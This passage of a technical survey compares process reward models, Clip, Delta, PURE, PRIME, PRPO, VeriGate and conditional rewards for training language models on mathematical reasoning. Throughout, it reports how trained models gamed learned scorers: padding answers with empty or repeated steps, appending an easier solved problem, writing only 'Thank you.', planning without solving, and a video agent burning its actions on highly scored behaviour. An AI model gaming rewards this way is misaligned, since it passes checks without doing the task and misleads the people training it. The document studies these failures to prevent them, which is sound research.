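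Gains from partial credit do not always carry over to new problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model in stages for programs that built and then passed a verifier. The average reward on held-out problems was only 0.022 before training, and the model quickly learned to earn more. Later in training, its reward on the training problems kept rising while its results on held-out problems got worse. The paper treats this as overfitting and concludes that a higher verifier reward does not by itself show that a model has got better at writing verified programs.

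## The view that learned step scorers get gamed

A step reward improves training only if the score rises when the reasoning gets better. Outside formal proof, the scorer is usually a process reward model (PRM), which makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes whatever the PRM overrates more common. On this view, a learned step score worsens what training reinforces. Part of this problem comes from adding up the step scores, and would remain even if the PRM scored every step correctly.

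### A small bonus for every step

In the two-style example, style A takes three steps and is right 60% of the time, while style B takes nine steps and is right 50% of the time. Suppose a PRM gives every step a score of 0.9, and training adds $\alpha$ times the sum of these scores to the outcome reward. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{A: } 0.6 + 2.7\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + 8.1\alpha$$

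Style B gets more reward once $5.4\alpha$ exceeds 0.1, or when $\alpha$ is above about 0.019. The table shows the best mix of styles with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, again assuming training can change only the mix.

| $\alpha$ | Reward of style A | Reward of style B | Share of style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.627 | 0.581 | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 84% |
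| 0.03 | 0.681 | 0.743 | 99.9% |

A bonus that seems negligible compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer thus reverses the result and lowers accuracy from 60% to almost 50%. With larger weights, length can matter more than correctness. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a wrong nine-step response gets a reward of 1.62 if the PRM fails to detect the error, while a correct three-step response gets only 1.54.

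### Strings of empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. Every run included a success reward for a correct final answer, and some runs added a learned score. A correct answer earned a reward of 5 and each step score had a weight of 1, equivalent to $\alpha = 0.2$ in the example above, more than ten times the threshold.

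The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy accuracy is for responses in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and sampled accuracy is for responses in which it picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success + learned outcome score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
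| Success + step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Success + step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Success + step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Success + step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The learned outcome score made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the success reward already measures exactly. Plain step scores left the model worse than before training, and its accuracy fell further after the first epoch. Its responses also grew longer, with more and more steps.

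One of these responses was to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. It opened with steps that only named a task, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", and the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just one word or an emoji. The PRM gave those only 0.12 to 0.20, but even a low positive score adds to the total. The response's total score was 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, it must have had over 140 steps.

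Gao and colleagues' labelling method helps to explain the high scores. They used Monte Carlo labels, counting a step as correct if at least one of eight completions reached the right answer. An empty step doesn't change the chance of success, so it tends to get the same label as the step before it. Even a PRM that predicted these labels perfectly would reward empty steps. Adding up such scores repeats the error of summing Q-values.

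Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions, either with nonsense steps at the end or with copies of a step from the middle. The padded versions received far more reward than the originals. Two common remedies, subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, each still left some padded solutions ahead.

### What Clip and Delta repair

Gao and colleagues proposed two other remedies. Let $u_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a response with $K$ steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything above zero:

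$$r_k = \min(u_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A good step now earns nothing and a bad step loses reward, so padding can never raise the total. In the two-style example, a threshold of 0.9 reduces every step's reward to zero and restores A's lead of 0.10. However, Clip can introduce a bias towards short responses. If one step in ten scored 0.4 instead of 0.9, each step would lose 0.05 on average. At $\alpha = 0.2$, style A would lose 0.03 and style B 0.09, so A's lead would grow to 0.16.

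Delta replaces each score by its difference from the next one:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} u_k - u_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ u_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The differences cancel, so the PRM's scores contribute only $u_1$, the first step's score, to the total, even if the response contains 150 empty steps.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, but it does not meet the condition for that guarantee. Suppose the potential after step $k$ is $-u_k$ and each difference is counted when its second step ends, which does not affect the total. Every reward from the second step on is then a change in potential, and the last one brings the potential to zero, as the theorem requires. But Delta omits the reward for the first step. Potential-based shaping would set that reward to $-u_1 - \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the potential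 of the prompt, and all responses to that prompt would then have the same total bonus. Without it, each response's total bonus is its own $u_1$.

The leftover bonus can change the best policy. Suppose two correct responses have first steps with scores of 0.95 and 0.75. With the KL weight of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues used, the bonus multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. But the bonus cannot make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one, because $u_1$ is at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5.

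Delta also assigns credit differently from potential-based shaping, in which a step's own score does not affect the total reward from that step onwards. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta, this total is $\alpha u_k$ plus the outcome reward for every step except the last, which gets the outcome reward alone. Each step's own score therefore affects its credit, and writing one more high-scoring step gets more credit than finishing. Clip removes this incentive if applied first, because clipped scores are never positive. In practice, training with Delta alone was also stable over five epochs.

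The repaired scores helped only slightly. Across six Qwen models, combining Clip and Delta raised sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points over the success reward alone. Pass@16 changed by less than half a point for each model.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek initially had more success with step scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also tested the version that sums normalised step scores. With a 1.3B model, this step supervision beat outcome supervision on two benchmarks. But the outcome scores in that comparison also came from a learned model, so the result does not show that step scores are better than an exact answer checker.

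The normalisation does not prevent padding. If the average step in a group scores 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an empty step that scores 0.95 adds a full point to the sum. Gao and colleagues also tested normalised step scores. Greedy accuracy was 29.7% after two epochs, close to the result with the success reward, but had fallen to 12.4% after five, so a short run could have missed the problem.

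*DeepSeekMath* also warned that an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise a language model that has changed during training. The team retrained its scorer on new samples from the model, mixed with 10% of earlier data. Retraining improved results, especially in the first of two rounds.

A year later, DeepSeek gave up learned rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rejects them "whether outcome-based or process-based", citing reward hacking in large-scale training and the computation and complexity that retraining the scorer would add. The paper's R1-Zero model was trained only with fixed rules that checked its answers and format. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a model can make very large gains without step scores.

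DeepSeek also recorded PRMs among its early failures while developing R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, lists three reasons: general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, checking any one step is difficult, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". "Inevitably" is too strong, since Clip and Delta prevented the collapse in smaller runs. The difficulty of defining a step is a separate problem that better scoring would not solve.

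The example of reward hacking in *DeepSeek-R1* involves a learned model that judged how helpful responses to general requests were, not a PRM. This model was based on 66,000 pairs of responses. As training continued, the scores it gave rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

DeepSeek did keep some reward shaping. R1-Zero had often mixed English and Chinese, so R1's training added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A program can calculate this share exactly, and the share never exceeds 1, however long the response is. In a test with a 7B model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

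### Learned outcome judges fail too

The helpfulness example suggests that judging whole responses doesn't protect against gaming. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of judge on mathematics in *ScalePRM*. They trained three 14B models to assess solutions. One, an outcome reward model (ORM), gave only a final verdict on the answer. The second judged every step before giving its verdict, and the third also wrote out a reason for each judgment. They then trained a 7B model with GRPO, using only the final verdict as the reward and no answer checker.

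With both step-by-step judges, the average reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates. With the ORM, training went smoothly until about update 400, then suddenly collapsed. In all three cases, accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

The model had learned to append a different, easier problem to its answer and solve that one correctly. In one case, it was asked how many minutes a walk would take. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by a number and got full reward. None of these runs added up step scores, so summing them cannot explain the failure. Judging each step first did not help, and in this comparison the step-by-step judges failed sooner.

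A format check that required exactly one answer and allowed no text after it stopped this trick. With the check in place, the 7B model learned more from the judge that wrote out its reasons than from an exact answer checker. It averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% with the checker, and its pass@16 was at least as high on all six. The judge was twice the size of the model in training and had learned from the verdicts of a 32B model, so it may have supplied information that a checker does not. Still, the result is strong evidence against the view that learned rewards always do more harm than good.

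A model can game a reward even if the reward involves no trained judge. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common answer among 16 solutions, training went well for about 150 updates, but the model then learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Different formulas, different tricks

Rahman and colleagues also tried several ways of including the step judgments in the reward, and the model exploited each formula differently. One reward combined the verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0, with the share of steps judged correct:

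$$r = 0.6\,y + 0.4\,\frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

An average can still reward padding, although it cannot grow without limit as a sum can. A five-step solution with one bad step earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 from the second term. Adding 15 trivial but correct steps raises this to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, because the bad step is then a smaller share of the total. The model split its work into smaller and smaller steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. Both solutions were correct, so the extra steps only made the later one longer. However, this reward gave the lowest average accuracy of the four formulas.

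Another formula, from earlier work, gave each step $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps. With this formula, the model did the opposite and put whole solutions into a single step. A fully correct solution earns 1 in total however many steps it has, but the algorithm subtracts the average step score for every step. If that average is 0.08, a ten-step solution nets 10 × (0.1 − 0.08) = 0.2, while a one-step solution nets 0.92.

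The most accurate formula used the step judgments only to filter the verdict's advantage. It reinforced a step only if the judge had marked it correct, and discouraged a step only if the judge had marked it incorrect. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this formula also made solutions longer and longer. The judge found few errors in long solutions, so the filter removed little.

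### Repetition and conditional rewards

Repetition is another form of padding. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model without an answer checker. They used either a standard PRM or PQM, a variant that learns to rank steps against each other. In both cases the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became very long and repetitive.

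They measured repetition by counting short word sequences:

$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{total number of sequences}}$$

They calculated this for two-word and three-word sequences and took the higher value. A three-word phrase written ten times in a row contains 29 two-word sequences, only three of them distinct, so its repetition is about 0.90. Under both scorers, repetition rose almost to its maximum of 1. In one response, the model made an arithmetic error, started the problem again, repeated a few short lines and ended with a string of fragments such as "Let" and "Let9".

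Their alternative, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ takes the solution past the point of recovery, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is $\log(1-h_t)$. Added up over a response of $T$ steps, the rewards give

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1-h_t) = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t) = \log S_T,$$

where $S_T$ is the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. A harmless empty step has $h_t = 0$ and earns nothing. Three steps with a 10% risk each give $S_T = 0.73$, and nine such steps give 0.39, so the longer solution earns less unless its individual steps are safer.

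Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S_t$ as the potential. The shaping guarantee does not apply, because the potential of a finished response is not zero. The total reward still includes the first step's score under Delta and the last step's score under CRM. In runs without a checker, $\log S_T$ is the entire reward. CRM is then a learned outcome scorer whose score is split across the steps, and a response could still exploit errors that CRM fails to detect.

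No such exploitation appeared in the reported training. The table gives results for the 7B model, with plain averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 36.9% | 10.0% |
| Logarithm of the PRM's score | 35.3% | 16.6% |
| CRM with $1-h_t$ as the reward | 36.8% | 13.3% |
| CRM with $\log(1-h_t)$ | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| Answer checker only | 43.7% | 30.0% |
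| CRM with $\log(1-h_t)$ and answer checker | 49.7% | 33.3% |

CRM did better than the answer checker on average. The gap on the AIME is less reliable than it looks, since that test has only 30 problems and CRM solved three fewer of them when the checker was added.

The two altered versions of the reward test the scorer and the formula separately. The first keeps the scorer but uses $1-h_t$ instead of its logarithm, and reward hacking returned. The second takes the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's score, which is a similar formula with a different scorer, and it also failed. In these runs, neither the scorer nor the formula was enough by itself.

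Both of these versions failed by producing much shorter responses, and the sign of the step rewards can explain this in only one of them. The logarithms are never positive, so each extra step can lower the total reward. But $1-h_t$ is never negative, so summing it over steps should favour longer responses.

### Two separate weaknesses

Using a learned scorer and adding up step scores can each cause reward hacking on their own. Adding up step scores would cause it even if a perfect checker judged whether each step was valid. In the problem about pens, rewriting 3p = 15 as 15 = 3p is a valid step that makes no progress, but a model could keep swapping the sides indefinitely and collect a reward each time. The appended matrix problem shows that a learned scorer causes reward hacking even when it gives only one score per response.

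How much damage a learned score does also depends on the rest of the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the learned outcome score was capped and the exact success reward stayed in place, so a model could gain little by fooling the scorer. Summed step scores had no cap, so a long string of empty steps could earn many times the reward of 5 for a correct answer. The models that appended extra problems were trained with no exact reward to limit this behavior.

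The two weaknesses also need different fixes. PURE, a training method that values a step by the lowest score still to come instead of the sum, removes the reward for piling up steps. Zhang and colleagues note that it is still prone to reward hacking when there is no answer checker. PRIME addresses the step scorer's mistakes by updating the scorer throughout training, but it needs an answer checker to do so.

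## The view that step rewards work when tied to the outcome

Training rewards padding and other tricks because a model can raise its step scores without getting closer to the right answer. Some researchers conclude that the problem is how training combines step scores and how loosely it ties them to the final answer, so they keep the step scores and change one or both of these.

### Credit from the worst step

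Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from a mismatch. Researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions usually rate each solution by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can spoil the whole. In reinforcement learning, they add the scores up instead. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too, so the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big]$$

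If $w$ is the worst step, step $t$ gets the credit

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it. Later steps get nothing because they cannot change the minimum. For a solution with a serious error in its third step, the two kinds of credit look like this:

| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Worst-step credit |
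|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summed credit strongly reinforces the opening and barely discourages the error. Worst-step credit makes everything up to and including the error less likely.

Existing training programs add up rewards, so PURE rescales the scores before the program sums them:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

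The lowest score gets the largest weight, and lowering the temperature $T$ increases its share. The third step gets 59% of the weight at $T = 1$ and more than 99.99% at $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments. At $T = 0.1$, the rescaled scores are about 0, 0, −0.7 and 0. Summing them from each step onwards gives the last column of the table.

With worst-step credit, extra steps no longer add reward. In the two-style example, if the PRM gives every step 0.9, both styles have a worst score of 0.9, and their rewards differ only through accuracy. But a longer solution has more chances of a low score. If one step in ten, at random, scores 0.4 instead, the worst score averages 0.76 for the three-step style and 0.59 for the nine-step style. Worst-step credit can therefore favour short solutions, as Clip can.

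PURE also loses some of the precision that makes step scores attractive. In the problem about pens, the two correct opening steps get −1, just as they do under the outcome reward. In a failed solution, worst-step credit differs from an outcome score mainly in that it doesn't penalize the steps after the error.

### PURE in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The outcome-only runs used the answers to all the problems, while the combined runs used the answers to about 800 and step scores alone for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best saved version of each model.

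| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.5% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Outcome only | 40.6% | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, worst-step credit | 40.3% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Step scores and a tenth of the answers | 43.3% | 47.6% | 53.3% |

With summed credit, training of the 7B mathematics model collapsed at step 25, whether or not a tenth of the answers were available. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, well below the base model's. One training example suggests why. The model wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, several of them wrong. The planning steps got summed credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solution step got negative credit, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

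With worst-step credit, runs that used step scores needed only about 30% of the training steps to match the outcome-only run's accuracy on a sample of MATH. On the 7B mathematics model, the combined run finished five points ahead of the outcome-only run, but most of that lead comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, of which the combined run solved 33 and the outcome-only run 24. Without it, the lead is less than one point. On the other two models, the combined runs still lead by about 3.5 points with that benchmark excluded, so the combination probably helps.

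Choosing the best saved version also hides the reward hacking that came later. When the 7B mathematics model trained on step scores alone, it began to game the PRM at training step 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues conclude that worst-step credit delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

### Three kinds of hacking and a sudden collapse

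Planning without solving was one of three kinds of hacking that the team saw, and worst-step credit removed it. Another kind came from the baseline. One version of the algorithm subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from every step, so the model learned to write one enormous step, as Rahman and colleagues' model did under a similar formula. Subtracting the baseline token by token fixed this.

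In the remaining kind, which caused the failure at step 270, the model stopped answering and wrote only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A PRM of this type scores each step without access to later steps, so it can give a harmless phrase a high score even when that phrase is the whole response. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help when the only step scores high. Using known answers to give an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did help, because an empty response never earns that reward.

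The answer checker can also miss flaws in a response. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run with Qwen2.5-7B. Up to training step 360, none of the responses marked correct was highly repetitive. At step 361, a few long, repetitive responses passed the check and earned the reward. Accuracy had collapsed by step 365. The team tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition measure didn't detect.

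Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also found that a PRM trained on labelled steps led to rapid reward hacking. They built another scorer without labels. A language model reads several solutions together, with a marker for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and the scorer learns to place the first error where those markers are most probable. Reward hacking still occurred with this scorer, but less often and less severely. A 1.5B Qwen mathematics model trained with it ended up 4% more accurate than with an outcome reward. This result fits poorly with the view that step scores need a tie to the outcome, because the better scorer was trained without any information about right answers.

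### PRIME retrains its scorer on outcomes

A frozen scorer becomes less reliable as the model's writing moves away from the scorer's training data, and retraining it on new step labels would be very expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for these labels by using implicit scores. In its method, PRIME, the reward $r_\phi(y_t)$ of a token is $\beta$ times the log ratio of its probability under the scoring model $\pi_\phi$ to its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced these scores. In its experiments, adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the outcome labels brought no further improvement.

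PRIME begins with three copies of the same fine-tuned model: the one in training, the scorer and the reference. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt, four in the main runs.
2. A checker marks each response 1 or 0, and a filter drops some prompts according to how many responses were right.
3. The scorer and the reference give every token its reward.
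4. The scorer trains on the same responses and marks.
5. The algorithm calculates one advantage from the marks and another from the token rewards, and adds them together.
6. PPO's clipped objective updates the model.

In the fourth step, the scorer learns to predict the mark $R$ from the total $r_\phi(y)$ of a response's token rewards. Its predicted chance of a right answer is $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating the usual loss for such predictions gives an update in the direction

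$$\beta\,\big(R - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)$$

This has the form of a policy gradient on the outcome reward, with the scorer's prediction in place of the baseline. At the start, the scorer and the reference are identical, so every token reward is 0 and every prediction is 0.5. Training then raises the probability the scorer assigns to tokens in right answers and lowers it for tokens in wrong answers. The token rewards therefore carry over information about outcomes from earlier rollouts to new ones, and contain no separate judgment of whether a step is valid.

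### Where PRIME's gain comes from

Cui and colleagues added PRIME to four algorithms and trained a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 240 steps with each. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method. The table shows unweighted averages over five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
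|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only run in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME still roughly halved the training time. In runs extended to 800 steps, it kept a lead of 3.7%. If step rewards only sped up training, the outcome-only run should have narrowed the gap by then, though it might still do so in a longer run.

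Retraining the scorer was essential. The team trained one scorer in advance on 500,000 additional responses, then used it both frozen and with continued training. The frozen scorer was good at distinguishing right responses from wrong ones at first, but got steadily worse as the model changed. The retrained scorer improved, and the model that learned from it did better. A scorer that began as a plain copy of the fine-tuned model worked better still, even without the advance training.

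In an appendix, Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged if a finished response has a potential of zero. Under PRIME, that potential is instead $r_\phi(y)$, the learned score of the whole response. With a perfect scorer, this score would equal the outcome reward plus a constant for the prompt, so the ranking of responses would stay the same, but an imperfect scorer can change the ranking.

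One of the paper's own comparisons isolates the effect of this extra term. Let $v_t$ be the sum of the token rewards before token $t$. One run used the implicit scores only as a baseline, and another used them as rewards:

$$A_t^{\text{baseline}} = R - v_t \qquad\qquad A_t^{\text{reward}} = R + \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_s) = R + r_\phi(y) - v_t$$

True potential-based shaping would produce the left-hand version. The right-hand version differs only by $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token of a response, and it performed clearly better. Much of PRIME's gain therefore seems to come from a learned score for the whole response, and less from distinguishing good tokens from bad ones. A run with $R + r_\phi(y)$ as the credit for every token would test this directly.

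Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates step values by sampling new completions. This was a rare test on a model outside the Qwen family, the 1.1B RhoMath. After 96 training steps, PRIME reached 18.8% accuracy in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.9 hours.

### PRPO adds step scores to the outcome advantage

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, use an ordinary frozen PRM and tie its scores to the outcome in the training update. They first trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model on step scores alone, and its responses shrank until it wrote only meaningless strings. Gao and colleagues had seen the opposite problem, padding. Every step score in their runs was positive, so more steps meant more reward, whereas Ding and colleagues subtracted the average score, so a weak step counted against the response.

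Their explanation concerns good steps that come late. Suppose the $t^*$ tokens before some point have an average advantage of $-a$, and the next token has a positive advantage $b$. One update then changes the probability of writing the text up to and including that token roughly in proportion to

$$b - a\,t^*$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, this is negative once more than ten tokens come before the good one. The penalties on the opening outweigh the later reward, so the model reaches the good token less often. The derivation assumes that the updates for different tokens don't interfere, and Ding and colleagues call their proof incomplete. The derivation explains why a response with a weak opening becomes rarer. A shorter response has fewer tokens to penalise, but the derivation doesn't explain why one should replace the weak response.

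PRPO divides each response into up to six segments, cutting where the entropy of the next-token probabilities peaks. The PRM gives each segment a score $u$ between 0 and 1, and every token in the segment gets the advantage

$$A_t = \frac{u - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R - \bar{R}\big)$$

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. $R$ is the outcome reward, +1 or −1 before a penalty for long responses, and $\bar R$ is the group's average. If half of the group is right, four segments would get these advantages:

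| PRM score | Step part alone | In a right response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.38 | +2.38 | +0.38 |
| 0.8 | +1.04 | +2.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | −1.04 | −0.04 | −2.04 |
| 0.6 | +0.35 | +1.35 | −0.65 |

The outcome shifts every segment by the same amount, so the PRM's scores still determine their order. A highly rated segment can gain probability even in a wrong response. If every response in the group is wrong and none is too long, the outcome part is zero and only the PRM's scores remain.

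On 500 MATH problems, PRPO reached 64.4% with a 1.5B model and 72.0% with a 7B model, compared with 61.2% and 69.8% for GRPO. In the same set-up, PURE reached 64.2% and 71.4%, and adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave 64.0% and 71.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between these three ways of using a PRM are too small to rank them. The results do suggest that all three are slightly better than GRPO.

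PRPO was also fragile. When Ding and colleagues cut the 1.5B model's responses into equal lengths instead of at entropy peaks, accuracy was 29.8%, and with random cuts it was 2.4%. They think such segments mix right and wrong reasoning, so training reinforces or discourages both together. In another variant, they replaced the fixed constants 0.5 and 0.289 with the mean and standard deviation of the current rollouts. Accuracy rose to 64.0%, then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. All of these runs included the outcome reward, so adding it to the step scores is not enough to keep training stable.

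### VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt fails

PRPO lets the PRM influence every update, even when the outcomes already distinguish good responses from bad ones. *VeriGate* computes the advantage from step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the update is ordinary GRPO, and if every answer is right, the prompt has no effect.

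Groups in which every answer is wrong are common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts 66% of the time. The 1.5B Qwen model in the paper's experiments failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH prompts before training and 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO.

For these groups, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from each step onwards and normalises the sums across the group. With $r_{i,k}$ as the score of step $k$ in response $i$, the advantage of step $j$ is

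$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if a trick raises all the sums equally or multiplies them by the same positive number, and argues that this makes the PRM harder to game.

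The proof does not cover padding, because extra steps raise some sums more than others. Suppose two failed responses have three and nine steps, and every step scores 0.9. The sums start at 2.7 for the short response and 8.1 for the long one, and the group mean is about 3.8. Every step of the short response gets a negative advantage, while the first five steps of the long one get positive advantages. The damage is limited because responses could not exceed 512 tokens in the 1.5B runs, and because the step scores have no influence on a prompt once one attempt succeeds.

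The table compares VeriGate with other methods on the 1.5B model, using plain averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation and uses no PRM.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
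| VeriGate's step credit on every prompt, without outcomes | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper's reported improvement of about 20% over GRPO is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the gain is 3.0, most of it from one benchmark, and 1.6 with a 7B model. The gate matters much more than the step credit. Adding the gate to the crude product of step scores raised accuracy by almost 17 points, and VeriGate's finer credit then added about one more. Dr. GRPO came close to VeriGate without using any step scores.

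A separate experiment used only the 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after an epoch of GRPO. The model trained on these problems with VeriGate averaged 24.7% across the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9% for GRPO. The step scores provided a useful training signal where outcomes provided none, but they didn't get the model past the base-model barrier on the hard problems, where its success rate stayed close to zero.

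The gate reduced gaming of the PRM. When the product of step scores was the only reward, the trained model's responses earned an average of 0.51 from the PRM used in training and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, an independent PRM. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this test, so the higher score from the training PRM did not come from solving more problems.

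### How much the step signal still contributes

When outcomes control the update, step scores are unlikely to ruin training, but they can also improve it less. Gains over outcome-only training are typically two to five percentage points. Some of that comes from changes that have little to do with judging steps, such as a learned score for the whole response in PRIME or a remedy for groups with no successes in VeriGate.

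A better-chosen step score can retain more of its value. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, score a partial solution by how much it helps a group of small models:

$$g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) - q_s(x, \varnothing)$$

Here $q_s(x,p)$ is the chance that small model $s$ solves problem $x$ when it continues from the partial solution $p$, and $q_s(x,\varnothing)$ is its chance from scratch. A scorer learns to rank partial solutions by this gain, averaged over the small models, and the reward for each new segment is the change in score it produces. Like the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, this ties the step score to how often another model reaches the right answer.

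Adding this signal to GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 7B Qwen mathematics model from 55.2% to 58.1%. When Zhou and colleagues removed the outcome reward, training on an ordinary PRM improved at first and then collapsed, while training on the gain-based scorer remained stable. What a step score measures can therefore matter as much as whether it is used with an outcome reward.

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, often with a PRM from the same family. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because final answers are easy to check reliably. Without such a check, there is no trustworthy outcome to tie the step scores to.

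*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested step rewards on a video-editing agent. With a fixed weight on the step rewards, the agent did worse than with outcome-only GRPO on every task type except Fine Cut. After update 30, its step reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It used up its allowed actions on behaviour that the step judge scored highly, and 44.1% of its attempts ended before it delivered a result, compared with 0.3% under outcome-only training.

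The researchers then reduced the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that only outcomes counted afterwards. The early step rewards had a lasting benefit on Fine Cut, where the agent improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training. They made little difference on the other three types of task, with an average score of 0.568 against 0.559 from outcomes alone.

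## The view that the outcome reward should be reshaped instead

Some researchers change how training rewards whole responses and leave individual steps unscored. Most of these changes favour either variety among correct answers or a certain form of answer, such as a short one.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

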